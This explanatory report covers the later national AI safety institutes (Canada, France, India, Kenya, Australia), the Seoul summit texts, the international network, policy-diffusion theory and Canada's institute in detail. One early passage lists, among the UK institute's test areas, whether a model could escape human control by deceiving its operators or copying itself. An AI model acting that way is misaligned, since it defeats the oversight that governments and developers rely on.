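# Later AI safety institutes: Canada, France, India, Kenya and Australia

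## What is an AI safety institute, and what did governments agree at Seoul?

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems and advises the state on their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Canada, France, India, Kenya and Australia followed in 2024 and 2025 by founding an institute, linking existing agencies, or joining the international network that the institutes formed in November 2024.

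These five countries are the later entrants. The early institutes are those that existed before the Seoul summit of May 2024, above all the British and American ones. It is unclear why the five followed. A government might copy an institute because it has seen evidence that the original works, or because the countries it likes to be grouped with have one. Any answer depends on how much a government had to do to count as having joined, which was very little under the 2024 texts.

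### What such an institute does

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the fullest early description of such an institute's job. The UK institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unexpected advances in AI, and it had three tasks. It would run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It would do basic research on safety, including how to test better. It would also share information among companies, academics, the public and other governments, on a voluntary basis.

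Its first evaluations were to cover four areas: whether a model makes it easier to commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon; how it affects society, for example through bias or manipulation; whether a determined user can break its safeguards; and whether it could escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself. Ministers wanted the state to do this because companies were testing their own models and outsiders could not verify the results, and because tests involving national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

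In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), CSIS, a think tank in Washington, divided the work of AI safety institutes into research, testing and guidance, and noted that it is unusual for one government office to do all three. The institutes focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But CSIS warned that some people also use "AI safety" for weaker systems, or include ethics and bias in it, so two governments can use the term for rather different work.

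None of this is regulation, which would let a government order a company to do something and punish it for refusing. British ministers said their institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Wählisch (2026) describes the consequences in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. An institute may find a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or hand the model over for more tests. It has access to models only because companies allow it, so it may lose access to a company's next model if it criticizes the company harshly. A company can also report that a government tested its model without disclosing what the testers found.

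Some people regard this weakness as an advantage. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Germany was planning an institute in 2026, interest groups wanted it clearly separate from the regulators so that developers would cooperate on the basis of trust. CSIS compared the institutes with the American highway safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. The comparison slightly overstates the institutes' power, because the highway agency can also force a recall. The definition includes "usually" because the European Union's AI Office does the work of an institute and also enforces the EU's AI Act.

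A government can quickly set up an institute that has no powers of compulsion, because it doesn't need a new law. The American institute operated for its first year without authorisation from Congress, and in October 2024 companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to provide it, according to CSIS. Because setting up such an institute takes little effort, the fact that a government has done so is poor evidence of its motives.

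### Two announcements around Bletchley

Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced the American institute at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, as Sandle and Shepardson reported in *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (2023). Britain's dates from the next day, according to *Established AI Safety Institute*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of policy changes. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had launched earlier that year.

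The British institute is a research organisation inside the ministry for science and technology. The American one was placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and given the kind of work NIST already did: helping to develop standards for testing AI models, writing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. The founding announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), came six months before Seoul and already included a promise to work with similar institutes in allied countries, including the British one.

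Japan, Singapore and the European Union had their own bodies by early 2024. The original British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and says it tests leading AI systems before release and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. The Trump administration renamed the original American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, as Wählisch notes, gave national security, innovation and American competitiveness more weight in its mission.

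### The wording of the Seoul Statement

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, a general text on AI, and annexed a shorter text on science to it. CSIS calls that annex, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the founding document of the network. The G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union signed it. Of the later entrants, Canada, France and Australia signed, but India and Kenya did not.

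The Statement does not oblige a signatory to found an institute. In its only passage about founding anything, the leaders "commend the collective work to create or expand" certain bodies. Commending means praising work that somebody is already doing, so a country with no institute and no plan for one could sign that sentence in good faith. The passage also mentions institutes only as one example of "public and/or government-backed institutions", so an existing laboratory or agency would fit just as well.

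The passages on cooperation are hardly stricter. The leaders express a "shared intent to take steps" toward a common scientific understanding. These steps "may include" exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents, building evaluations together and setting up shared technical resources. The short text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" three times. The network itself is a "shared ambition". Signatories declared only that they intended to cooperate, and the text sets no deadline, budget or test for membership.

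The Declaration comes a little closer to a promise. In it, the leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". This wording does not commit any government to starting a new effort, and it counts regulators among the relevant institutions.

Pralle and colleagues describe Germany's June 2026 decision to found an institute as carrying out a "commitment" under the Statement to support the development of institutes and nurture networks between them. Their paraphrase is closer to the wording of the Declaration than to that of the Statement, which is its annex. A government can also support the development of institutes without having one, as Germany did for two years after signing. "Commitment" may be a fair description of what Germany's partners expected,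 but it overstates what the text requires.

The British government also overstated what the Statement contains. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, issued the same day, said the agreement had "committed nations to work together" on a network of bodies "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute", which it said had £100 million of initial funding. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, added that after Britain launched its institute "numerous countries followed suit". The release names only the United States, Japan and Singapore, and the American announcement had come within days of the British one. Sunak described having an institute as following Britain's lead, which is how one might talk to governments that want to belong. His remark is evidence of how Britain promoted the idea, but not of why other governments adopted it.

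India and Kenya joined on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, when their ministers, those of 25 other countries and a representative of the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets through their "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". The phrase "other relevant institutions" covers nearly any public body with an interest in AI, and the ministers acknowledged at the outset that they had "different domestic capacities".

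### A network of institutes and "offices"

Raimondo used the Seoul summit to announce a global network of institutes and a first meeting in the San Francisco area, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The American hosts expected technical experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office" to attend, according to NIST's September announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). By then the network included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, which had signed in Seoul.

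The members met on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists ten members: Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. They had already piloted a joint testing exercise, and on 21 November they issued a mission statement as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). It has four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, common practices for testing them, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development". Each priority is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", much as in Seoul.

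In the first sentence, the members describe themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety and evaluation, and this wording determined who could take part. An office needs a mandate from its government and some connection with the subject. A unit in a ministry or a national science agency would qualify, even if it were decades old and spent most of its time on other things. The members also call themselves "technical organisations", but they set out no procedure for checking this.

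France, Kenya and Australia joined this way. Shortly before the meeting, CSIS could identify no named institute in any of the three, and took their inclusion as a sign that more institutes were coming. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, was putting 2.2 million Australian dollars a year into research on the risks of AI-generated content, which made Australia one of only three governments in the funding package that NIST announced for the launch.

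The network needed a wider term than "institute" because the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, has regulatory duties, and is only loosely an institute. The phrase therefore doesn't show that the drafters meant to let latecomers in, but it did allow a country to join the network first and decide later, if ever, whether to set up an institute. The distinction has since blurred. In September 2026 Wählisch counted Kenya among the countries with an AI safety institute, which suggests that network membership can be mistaken for having one.

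The network dropped the word "safety" from its name a year after its launch. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, and the British institute used the new name in a statement on 8 December, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, gives the official reason as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

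That doesn't explain much. The US had removed "safety" from its own institute's name earlier the same year. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the aims of American participation as practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Neither announcement links the two renamings, but the American one may have prompted the network's.

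As far as the public record shows, the network's membership in December 2026 is the same as in November 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which followed a meeting in Seoul in July, lists the same ten members, and Germany's new institute is meant to join but has not yet done so. India is the only later entrant outside the network. The members still arranged to hold their next meeting at the AI Impact Summit, which the Indian government was hosting in February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

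## How can learning be told apart from a wish to belong?

The Seoul texts required so little of governments that joining the group reveals almost nothing about a government's reasons. Political scientists have faced the same problem in studying how other policies spread, from privatisation to smoking bans. They call it policy diffusion when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that others choose it. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening article of a collection on how free markets and democracy spread around the world, describes four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

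Governments may also have decided independently. Similar policies at similar times don't rule this out, because governments may be reacting to the same event. Every government could watch chatbots improve in 2023, and several could have separately concluded that the state needed people who understood them. Gilardi (2016) warns that growing similarity between policies is a reason to look for diffusion but is not the same as diffusion. For AI safety institutes, though, some influence from abroad is close to certain, because Canada, India and Australia all used the name that Britain and the United States had introduced. The dispute is about what kind of influence it was.

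### Four ways for a policy to spread

Coercion means that a powerful country changes a weaker one's incentives, for example by threatening force, attaching conditions to a loan, or exploiting its hold on information or expertise. Simmons and colleagues expect anyone alleging coercion to name the powerful actor, prove that it favoured the policy, and identify the channel through which it applied pressure. Britain and the United States openly wanted other countries to follow their example, and they knew more about testing models than most. But this was only encouragement unless a reluctant government gave way.

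Competition means that a government adopts a policy because its economic rivals have, and it fears losing investment or exports if it doesn't. Tax cuts are the usual example. This explanation fits AI safety institutes poorly, because a body without powers neither adds to AI companies' burdens nor reduces them. A government might still want a say in how institutes test models if it expects its own companies to face those tests one day. But that benefit is distant, and Simmons and colleagues note that theories of competition assume effects in the short to medium term.

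Learning is a change in what policymakers believe, or in how confident they are, because of new evidence. In economists' version, an official starts with a rough idea of which explanation is most likely, and each new piece of evidence shifts that idea and reduces uncertainty. The official may still learn the wrong lesson. Learning can concern means, such as whether an institute does better inside a ministry than outside it, or ends, such as whether the state should be testing AI models at all.

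Emulation means adopting a policy, whatever its results, because respected peers have it and having it marks membership of the group. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, call this imitation and distinguish it from learning, in which the policymaker looks at the action and its consequences rather than at the actor. For example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing another child get burned has learned, while one who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is emulating him.

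The difference is clear in theory and hard to measure. Shipan and Volden tried to measure it with the spread of antismoking laws among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They looked at restrictions on smoking in government buildings, on smoking in restaurants, and on young people's access to cigarettes, and estimated how likely a city was to adopt each law in a year when it didn't yet have it. Every mechanism got a stand-in:

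- for learning, the share of the state's population that already lived under such a law;
- for emulation, whether the nearest bigger city had the law;
- for competition, how many people lived in cities within ten miles that had no such law, and to which restaurants might therefore lose customers;
- for coercion, whether the state had its own law or barred cities from passing one.

They found signs of all four. Emulation faded faster than the others, and larger cities were better at learning and less inclined to emulate.

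None of these stand-ins measures motive directly. A city that follows its bigger neighbour may have studied the neighbour's results carefully. Shipan and Volden deal with this by putting all the measures into one model, so that the bigger-neighbour measure captures only what the others leave unexplained. Their measure of learning is a measure of the opportunity to learn. They defend it by pointing out that antismoking laws worked and that few cities repealed them, and concede that without such evidence it would be harder to say what anyone had learned. AI safety institutes lack such evidence because there is no agreed measure of whether an institute has made AI safer.

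Following the crowd can also be a kind of reasoning. Shipan and Volden point out that when many governments have adopted a policy and none has dropped it, policymakers may take this as a sign that it works. Economists call this herd behaviour. Simmons and colleagues describe models in which actors follow a few leaders and disregard their own information, which makes sense for each of them but can leave all of them worse off. A minister might think that institutes must be useful because Britain, the United States and Japan have them. This is learning only if news that those institutes were failing would have changed the minister's mind, and otherwise it is emulation.

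### Promises and demand at home

Two other explanations compete with these four. A government may found an institute because it promised other governments that it would, or because people at home wanted one.

Promise-keeping is weakened as an explanation because the Seoul texts didn't oblige anyone to found an institute. A government may still feel bound by what its partners expect. If so, its officials should mention the commitment when they justify the spending, and governments that signed the Seoul Statement should found institutes more often than similar governments that didn't. Even this pattern wouldn't distinguish learning from a wish to belong, because a government can sign a statement after studying the evidence or because it wants to be seen with the other signatories.

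Domestic demand is closer to the null hypothesis of Simmons and colleagues, that each government responds to conditions in its own country. Researchers may have lobbied for an institute, a parliamentary committee may have recommended one, or ministers may have wanted to reassure voters. Checking this explanation means looking for demand that predates the foreign example. If a country's scientists were asking for a public testing laboratory in 2022, they can't have got the idea from the British announcement, though they may have got a name for it and a better argument. Demand that appeared only after November 2023 is weaker evidence, because the people calling for an institute may themselves have been learning or emulating.

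### The suspicion about latecomers

The idea that latecomers mostly want to look respectable comes from research on organisations. In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, Tolbert and Zucker (1983) studied how American cities adopted civil service reform, which replaced patronage in city jobs with formal hiring procedures, between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted the reform quickly where a state required it and gradually elsewhere. Where it spread gradually, the reasons for adopting it seemed to change. Before about 1915, a city's characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt, which suggests that the early cities had particular problems to solve. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the reform had become something people expected of any proper city.

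They inferred the wish for legitimacy from the disappearance of a correlation, but a correlation can disappear for other reasons. If thirty years of experience had shown that the new procedures produced better clerks everywhere, cities of every kind would have adopted them because they had learned that the procedures worked. Local problems would then also have stopped predicting which cities adopted them.

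*Customization Or Conformity* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) had better evidence because it looked at what organisations adopted as well as when. It used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management, a set of practices for reducing errors and improving performance. Early adopters customised the practices to improve efficiency, while later adopters took the standard form and gained legitimacy from it. AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Customization or conformity*, adds that the researchers expected hospitals that conformed more closely to be less efficient, and that the evidence supported their account.

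In the hospital study, Westphal and colleagues also expected a hospital's contacts to have opposite effects at different stages. An early adopter whose partners had also adopted would conform less, presumably because it could draw on their experience to tailor the practices, while a late adopter with many such partners would conform more. Belonging to a network of institutes could therefore help a government design something suited to its own needs or push it towards a standard model, and membership alone doesn't show which has happened.

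The study is also weaker evidence about motive than it first appears. Later hospitals gained legitimacy, but this doesn't prove that they sought it. A hospital might have adopted the standard programme because its managers believed it worked, and gained approval as a side effect.

Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, returned to hospitals and quality management and disputed the claim that early adopters seek results while late ones seek legitimacy. They argue that wanting to do better and wanting to look better usually go together, and that early adopters want both. In their account, managers who adopt early see a chance to gain something, while those who adopt later fear what they will lose by holding out. This seems plausible for governments too. Britain plainly hoped that its institute would do useful work, and its ministers plainly also enjoyed having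 been first.

The antismoking study makes timing an even less reliable guide. Shipan and Volden expected emulation to happen quickly, since a city that only wants to resemble its neighbour has no results to wait for. Evidence about consequences may take months or years to arrive and then stays relevant. On this view, acting quickly is a sign of emulation. This only seems to contradict Tolbert and Zucker, because the two studies measure different delays. Tolbert and Zucker ask how late a city acted in the whole wave of reform, while Shipan and Volden ask how soon it acted after one particular neighbour. A government can act late in the wave but soon after its neighbour.

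The five later entrants may not be late. Simmons and colleagues say that diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve, with a few hesitant adopters, then a rush, then a levelling off. The network has ten members in a world of nearly two hundred states, so if institutes become common, Canada and even Australia will look like early adopters. The older studies justify at most a mild initial suspicion, which evidence about a particular government should easily be able to overturn.

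### What to look for in the record

The definitions and the hospital study suggest what kinds of evidence would help.

| Evidence | What learning would lead one to expect | What emulation would lead one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Results available at the time | The early institutes had produced something relevant to the decision | The government decided before there was much to study |
| Reasons given by officials | Particular findings or failures from abroad | The standing of the countries that already had an institute |
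| Design | Changes to the foreign model, with reasons | The original's name and form, whether or not they suited the country |
| Order of events | Some capacity to test AI, then membership | Membership first, capacity later or never |
| Money and work | A budget from the start, then evaluations and research | An announcement with little behind it |

The date of the decision limits what a government could have learned. In May 2024 the British and American institutes were six months old. They could have told a government how to recruit staff or persuade companies to hand over models, but they could hardly have said whether any of this reduced the risks. By late 2025 there were two years of work to look at, though a government deciding then may not have read any of it.

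Officials' public statements are easy to find, but they are also easy to fake. Ministers who want to belong also know that they should mention evidence, so general praise for international best practice is very weak evidence of learning. It is much stronger evidence if officials use a budget paper or a parliamentary answer to name a problem that the British institute had and explain what the government did differently because of it. A press release that mentions no such lesson is only weak evidence against learning, since press releases are short.

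Changes to the design are probably the best evidence of learning, but only when someone gave a reason for them. A government with little money may link up existing agencies because that is cheap, and the result will look like a thoughtful adaptation. A close copy doesn't prove emulation either, because a sensible learner would copy the original if it works well and conditions at home are similar.

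Simmons and colleagues note that taking part in international institutions can itself be a way to learn. Joining before having any capacity is therefore only sometimes a bad sign. A government with nobody able to test a model might join the network to watch others do it in a joint testing exercise, seeking a practical benefit rather than the prestige of membership. How it later used the methods it saw, if at all, would help to distinguish the two motives.

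An institute's funding and work are the strongest evidence that it was not only for show, but they are better evidence of what it became than of why the government founded it. An election or a round of cuts can leave an institute underfunded even if its founders took it seriously, and an institute founded for show may hire good people who insist on doing good work. A budget that the government fixed at the outset is therefore better evidence of motive than one that grew or shrank later.

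Another test is what followers do when a leader changes course. Gilardi observes that researchers can study how governments abandon policies in the same way as they study how governments adopt them. When Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, a government that mainly wanted to resemble them had more reason to change its own language and priorities soon afterwards than one that had found its safety work useful.

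### Combining the evidence: an invented example

These signs will often conflict for the same government. Writing them as odds makes it simple to combine them and easier to see where two people disagree. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose someone wants to know whether emulation or learning was the decisive motive for an imaginary government. Before looking at the evidence, they think the two are equally likely, so the odds for emulation are 1 to 1.

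The government then turns out to have joined the network before it employed anyone who could test a model. If 60% of governments driven by emulation would do this, and 20% of those driven by learning, this is three times as likely under emulation, so the odds for emulation rise from even to 3 to 1.

A planning document also turns up, in which officials changed a feature of the British model and explained what had gone wrong with it in Britain. Suppose that 40% of governments driven by learning would leave such a document behind, but only 10% of those driven by emulation. This observation is four times likelier under learning, so it divides the odds for emulation by four:

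1 × 3 × ¼ = 0.75

The odds for emulation are now 0.75 to 1, which is a probability of about 43% (0.75 divided by 1.75). The other 57% goes to learning. The 43% is how confident one should be that emulation was decisive, not the share of the government's motives that emulation made up.

The effect of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio of its probability under emulation to its probability under learning. A speech praising Britain's leadership might be very likely under emulation, but if it's just as likely under learning, the ratio is one and the speech doesn't change the odds. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone persuaded by the civil service study to start at 2 to 1 for emulation would end at 1.5 to 1, or 60%, after seeing the same evidence.

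The ratios can be multiplied only if the two observations are independent once the motive is fixed. Among governments driven by emulation, those that joined early must be as likely as the rest to produce the planning document, and the same must hold among governments driven by learning. This could easily be false. Perhaps emulating governments that join without staff feel exposed and hire consultants to write a respectable justification. If 20% of them produce such a document instead of 10%, the document is only twice as likely under learning. The odds for emulation are then 1 × 3 × ½, or 1.5 to 1, and the probability is again 60%. Changing this one assumption, which nobody could check, makes emulation the likelier motive.

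### Few cases and mixed motives

The method Shipan and Volden used for cities can't replace these judgments for these five countries. They had 675 cities, three kinds of law and 25 years of data, and they used much of it to separate the mechanisms from one another and from ordinary differences between cities. Canada, France, India, Kenya and Australia are only five cases, and there are at least six explanations, so many combinations of motives would fit the record equally well. Comparing the five also can't show what made joining more likely, because all of them joined in some way.

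The five decisions are not independent either. *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of this field, reports a consensus that diffusion is a consequence of interdependence, so the influence of one government on another is what is being studied. Researchers with data on hundreds of cities can build that influence into the model, but with only five countries it mostly reduces the amount of evidence. Canada, France and Australia signed the same Statement on the same day, and the governments that decided later saw what the earlier ones had chosen. In the extreme case, one government decided independently and the other four copied it. Signs of emulation in four of the five countries would then be weak evidence of how often governments emulate in general. Multiplying together the odds for all five would make the problem worse, because it would count the shared causes several times.

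Even perfect information about one country might not identify a single motive for creating its institute. Shipan and Volden write about cities as though each were a single decision-maker, and admit that this is shorthand for mayors, council members and officials. A government's motive is shorthand too. A prime minister might want an institute to announce at a summit, while the official who has to design it spends a month asking the British what they would do differently. Both motives were decisive if the institute needed both, but neither was if either alone would have been enough. The odds calculation leaves out both possibilities because it assumes that exactly one motive was decisive.

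A government may also have created an institute to emulate others but chosen its form by learning from them. It would then have decided to act before there were any results to study, but still changed the design for good reasons. Evidence for one motive would therefore not weaken the evidence for the other.

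## What did Canada set up in 2024, and what has it done since?

Canada was the first of the later entrants to found an institute. The government set aside C$50 million for it in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, and launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute that November. It mostly funds outside researchers. It also does some testing, but is less like the British institute than its name suggests.

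### From Bletchley to Montréal

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, first showed interest in an AI safety institute in an interview at the Bletchley summit, according to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024). Five months later, the government announced C$50 million for one, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package in the 2024 budget. About C$2 billion of the package was for computing power.

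The package was in addition to the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the government had launched in 2017 and renewed in 2021. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, put the strategy's budget at C$568.8 million and reported that it mainly helped universities recruit and keep leading AI researchers. The strategy worked with three national AI institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. These research centres are not AI safety institutes, but they became partners in the new body.

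In May 2024 Canada and Britain announced a partnership on the science of AI safety. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, the British institute and its future Canadian counterpart would exchange staff, and Canada would use British computing resources. Canada already had a budget by then, and its institute followed six months later.

Champagne launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024, eight days before the network's first meeting in San Francisco. The Government of Canada's launch release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), presented it as part of a wider plan that included a voluntary code of conduct for companies and a proposed law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill was already stalled in a parliamentary committee. It died two months later when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament,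 as Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. That left the institute, which has no regulatory power of its own, without the law it was supposed to complement.

### Who does the work

Three organisations share the institute's work. An office in the federal innovation department oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, runs a programme in which researchers compete for grants to study questions they propose. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses, including work on subjects such as cybersecurity and joint projects with institutes abroad.

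CIFAR received C$27 million, more than half of the original budget. That leaves C$23 million for the office and the National Research Council together, or C$4.6 million a year if they spend it evenly over the five years. CIFAR's money also helps the three national institutes hire staff scientists who work on safety.

Two academics direct the CIFAR programme: Catherine Régis, a specialist in health law at the Université de Montréal and Mila, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Nine other people joined them on its research council in February 2025. Much less is public about the office. The launch release promises a "dedicated office" but does not name a director or give the number of staff. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), the fullest official account of the institute's work, does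 not give these details either. The department prepared the note in case members of Parliament asked the minister about the institute.

The government chose this arrangement because Canada already had the researchers. In its launch release, it said that 10% of the world's top-tier AI researchers were Canadian, the second-largest share of any country, and that Canada ranked first in the G7 for AI papers per person. CIFAR was also already running the national AI strategy, so it knew how to choose and fund projects. A new state laboratory would probably have had to hire from Mila and the Vector Institute, which the government had spent years helping to build.

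As a result, the office can do little testing itself. When the institute opened, an unnamed senior official told Hemmadi that the government was still deciding which risks to test for, and whether to ask companies for models before release. The briefing note describes an office that leads on "policy coordination and international engagement". Testing is done by the National Research Council, by researchers with grants, or in joint exercises with other countries. All of these can cover models already on the market, but to test an unreleased one, the institute would need a company willing to hand it over and people cleared to handle it. The CIFAR programme isn't well suited to such secret work because it generally publishes its research.

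This may be a reasonable division of labour. Hemmadi reported that leading AI companies wanted the institutes to cooperate so that they wouldn't have to submit their models to each one. Canada may gain more from new research than from repeating a test that Britain has already done well. But the arrangement works only if Britain shares the results and Canada has people who can judge them.

### What the first C$50 million has paid for

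CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 research projects in 2025, according to its own review of the year, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Ten were Catalyst projects, which are short and speculative and typically get C$100,000 for up to a year. The other two were Solution Networks, which bring together larger teams for two or three years and get up to C$700,000 each.

One project Davidson highlights is CIPHER, a system for detecting coordinated disinformation campaigns. It is intended for civil society organisations, which rarely have the staff to follow thousands of accounts. The design keeps a "human in the loop", which generally means that software does the searching and a person checks the results before anyone acts on them. This check matters because a program could do harm by mistaking a real protest movement for a coordinated campaign.

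The Vector Institute's project is closer to the British institute's work. Its researchers compared 11 leading AI models for reliability and accuracy, to help judge whether they are safe to use where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital or a ministry can use a study like this to compare products without relying on their makers' figures, but a government can't use it to learn whether a company's next, unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. Davidson describes the aims of both projects but gives no findings for either.

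The two Solution Networks began in November 2025. One studies AI-generated material in the justice system, where a court may have to decide whether a recording is genuine. The other addresses dialect bias, the tendency of AI models to work less well for speakers of minority dialects.

The institute had started 13 projects at the National Research Council by late 2025, according to the briefing note, which is dated September but covers events up to November. The projects include work on detecting deepfakes, making robotic automation safe, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and new benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. The work on agents and evaluations is the part of the Canadian programme closest to the British institute's core work, but the note gives no budgets or results.

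The institute also published test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools with other members of the network at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In July it hosted the network's third meeting in person, in Vancouver, and with Australia published a research agenda on AI-generated content. It also joined a multilingual testing exercise led by Singapore and Britain, contributing work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Testing in these languages was sensible for a country with large immigrant communities, since safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages.

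In July 2025 Canada also promised C$1 million, paid through CIFAR, to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the British institute. Alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful actions. The fund had C$29 million from a coalition that included Amazon Web Services and the charity Schmidt Sciences, according to the Government of Canada (2025), and it offered researchers computing power and grants of up to C$1.8 million. Canada's contribution was about 3% of the fund, and less than the maximum grant. But that maximum is 18 times a typical Catalyst grant, so Canadian money could help fund larger projects than CIFAR's own programme supported.

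The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute took longer to publish guidance under its own name. According to its website, its first blog post came out on 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after the launch. The post advises evaluators on what information to publish about their tests so that readers can understand and trust the results. This advice is useful and suits an institute that relies on other people's tests.

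### A second C$50 million

In June 2026 the government of Mark Carney, who had succeeded Trudeau, published a national AI strategy called "AI for All". It promised another C$50 million for the institute to track emerging risks, advance technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models".

The money for the institute is probably new. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, presents it as a way "to expand the capabilities" of the institute. The strategy tends to label money from earlier budgets, such as the C$50 million "over five years through Budget 2025" for the national job bank, but it doesn't label the institute's money this way. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) also treats the money as a new commitment. Some caution is still warranted, because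 Canadian governments do announce the same AI money more than once. Almost 90% of the direct AI funding in the 2025 budget wasn't new, according to *Reflections on Canada's 2025 federal budget* by The Dais, a Canadian think tank.

The strategy doesn't say how many years the second C$50 million will cover, and CFJC Today, a local news site, described the whole document as "light on timelines and details". The first C$50 million provides C$10 million a year over five years. While the two overlap, the institute will have C$20 million a year if the second also runs for five years, or C$15 million if it runs for ten.

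The institute's place among the government's priorities has hardly changed. The strategy contains more than C$2.3 billion of spending, according to CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. The institute's share is about 2%, the same as in 2024, although AI became far more capable in between.

In September 2026, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that is trying to build a new kind of AI that is safe by design. Its founder is Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who started Mila. Even allowing for Germany's share, this is a lot of money compared with the C$100 million promised to the institute in total, and it pays for research, not testing. At a conference in Montréal on the same day, someone asked Solomon whether AI posed an existential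 risk. He replied that "we take all the risks seriously" and pointed to the institute's C$50 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026).

### Which models can the institute see?

More money won't necessarily give the institute access to unreleased models. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic let the Canadian government use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept in limited release because hackers might exploit it. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* and Reevely and Osman's (2026) *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* both report that the access went through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. The centre is a sensible choice for a model whose main danger is hacking, and it may well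 share what it learns. But the government's best-known access to a restricted model didn't go through the institute it had founded to study such models.

The institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto company, on safety research and testing. Cohere is Canada's only developer of frontier models, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*, so the institute depends on foreign companies for nearly everything else. The American institute had reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic by August 2024, before the Canadian one opened.

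In its June strategy, Canada promises to "proactively work with frontier AI companies" on cyber and national security threats. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada signed the declaration in November 2026 with other countries and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The declaration isn't a testing agreement, but it may make it easier to ask for access.

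### Too small, too slow, or aimed at the wrong risks?

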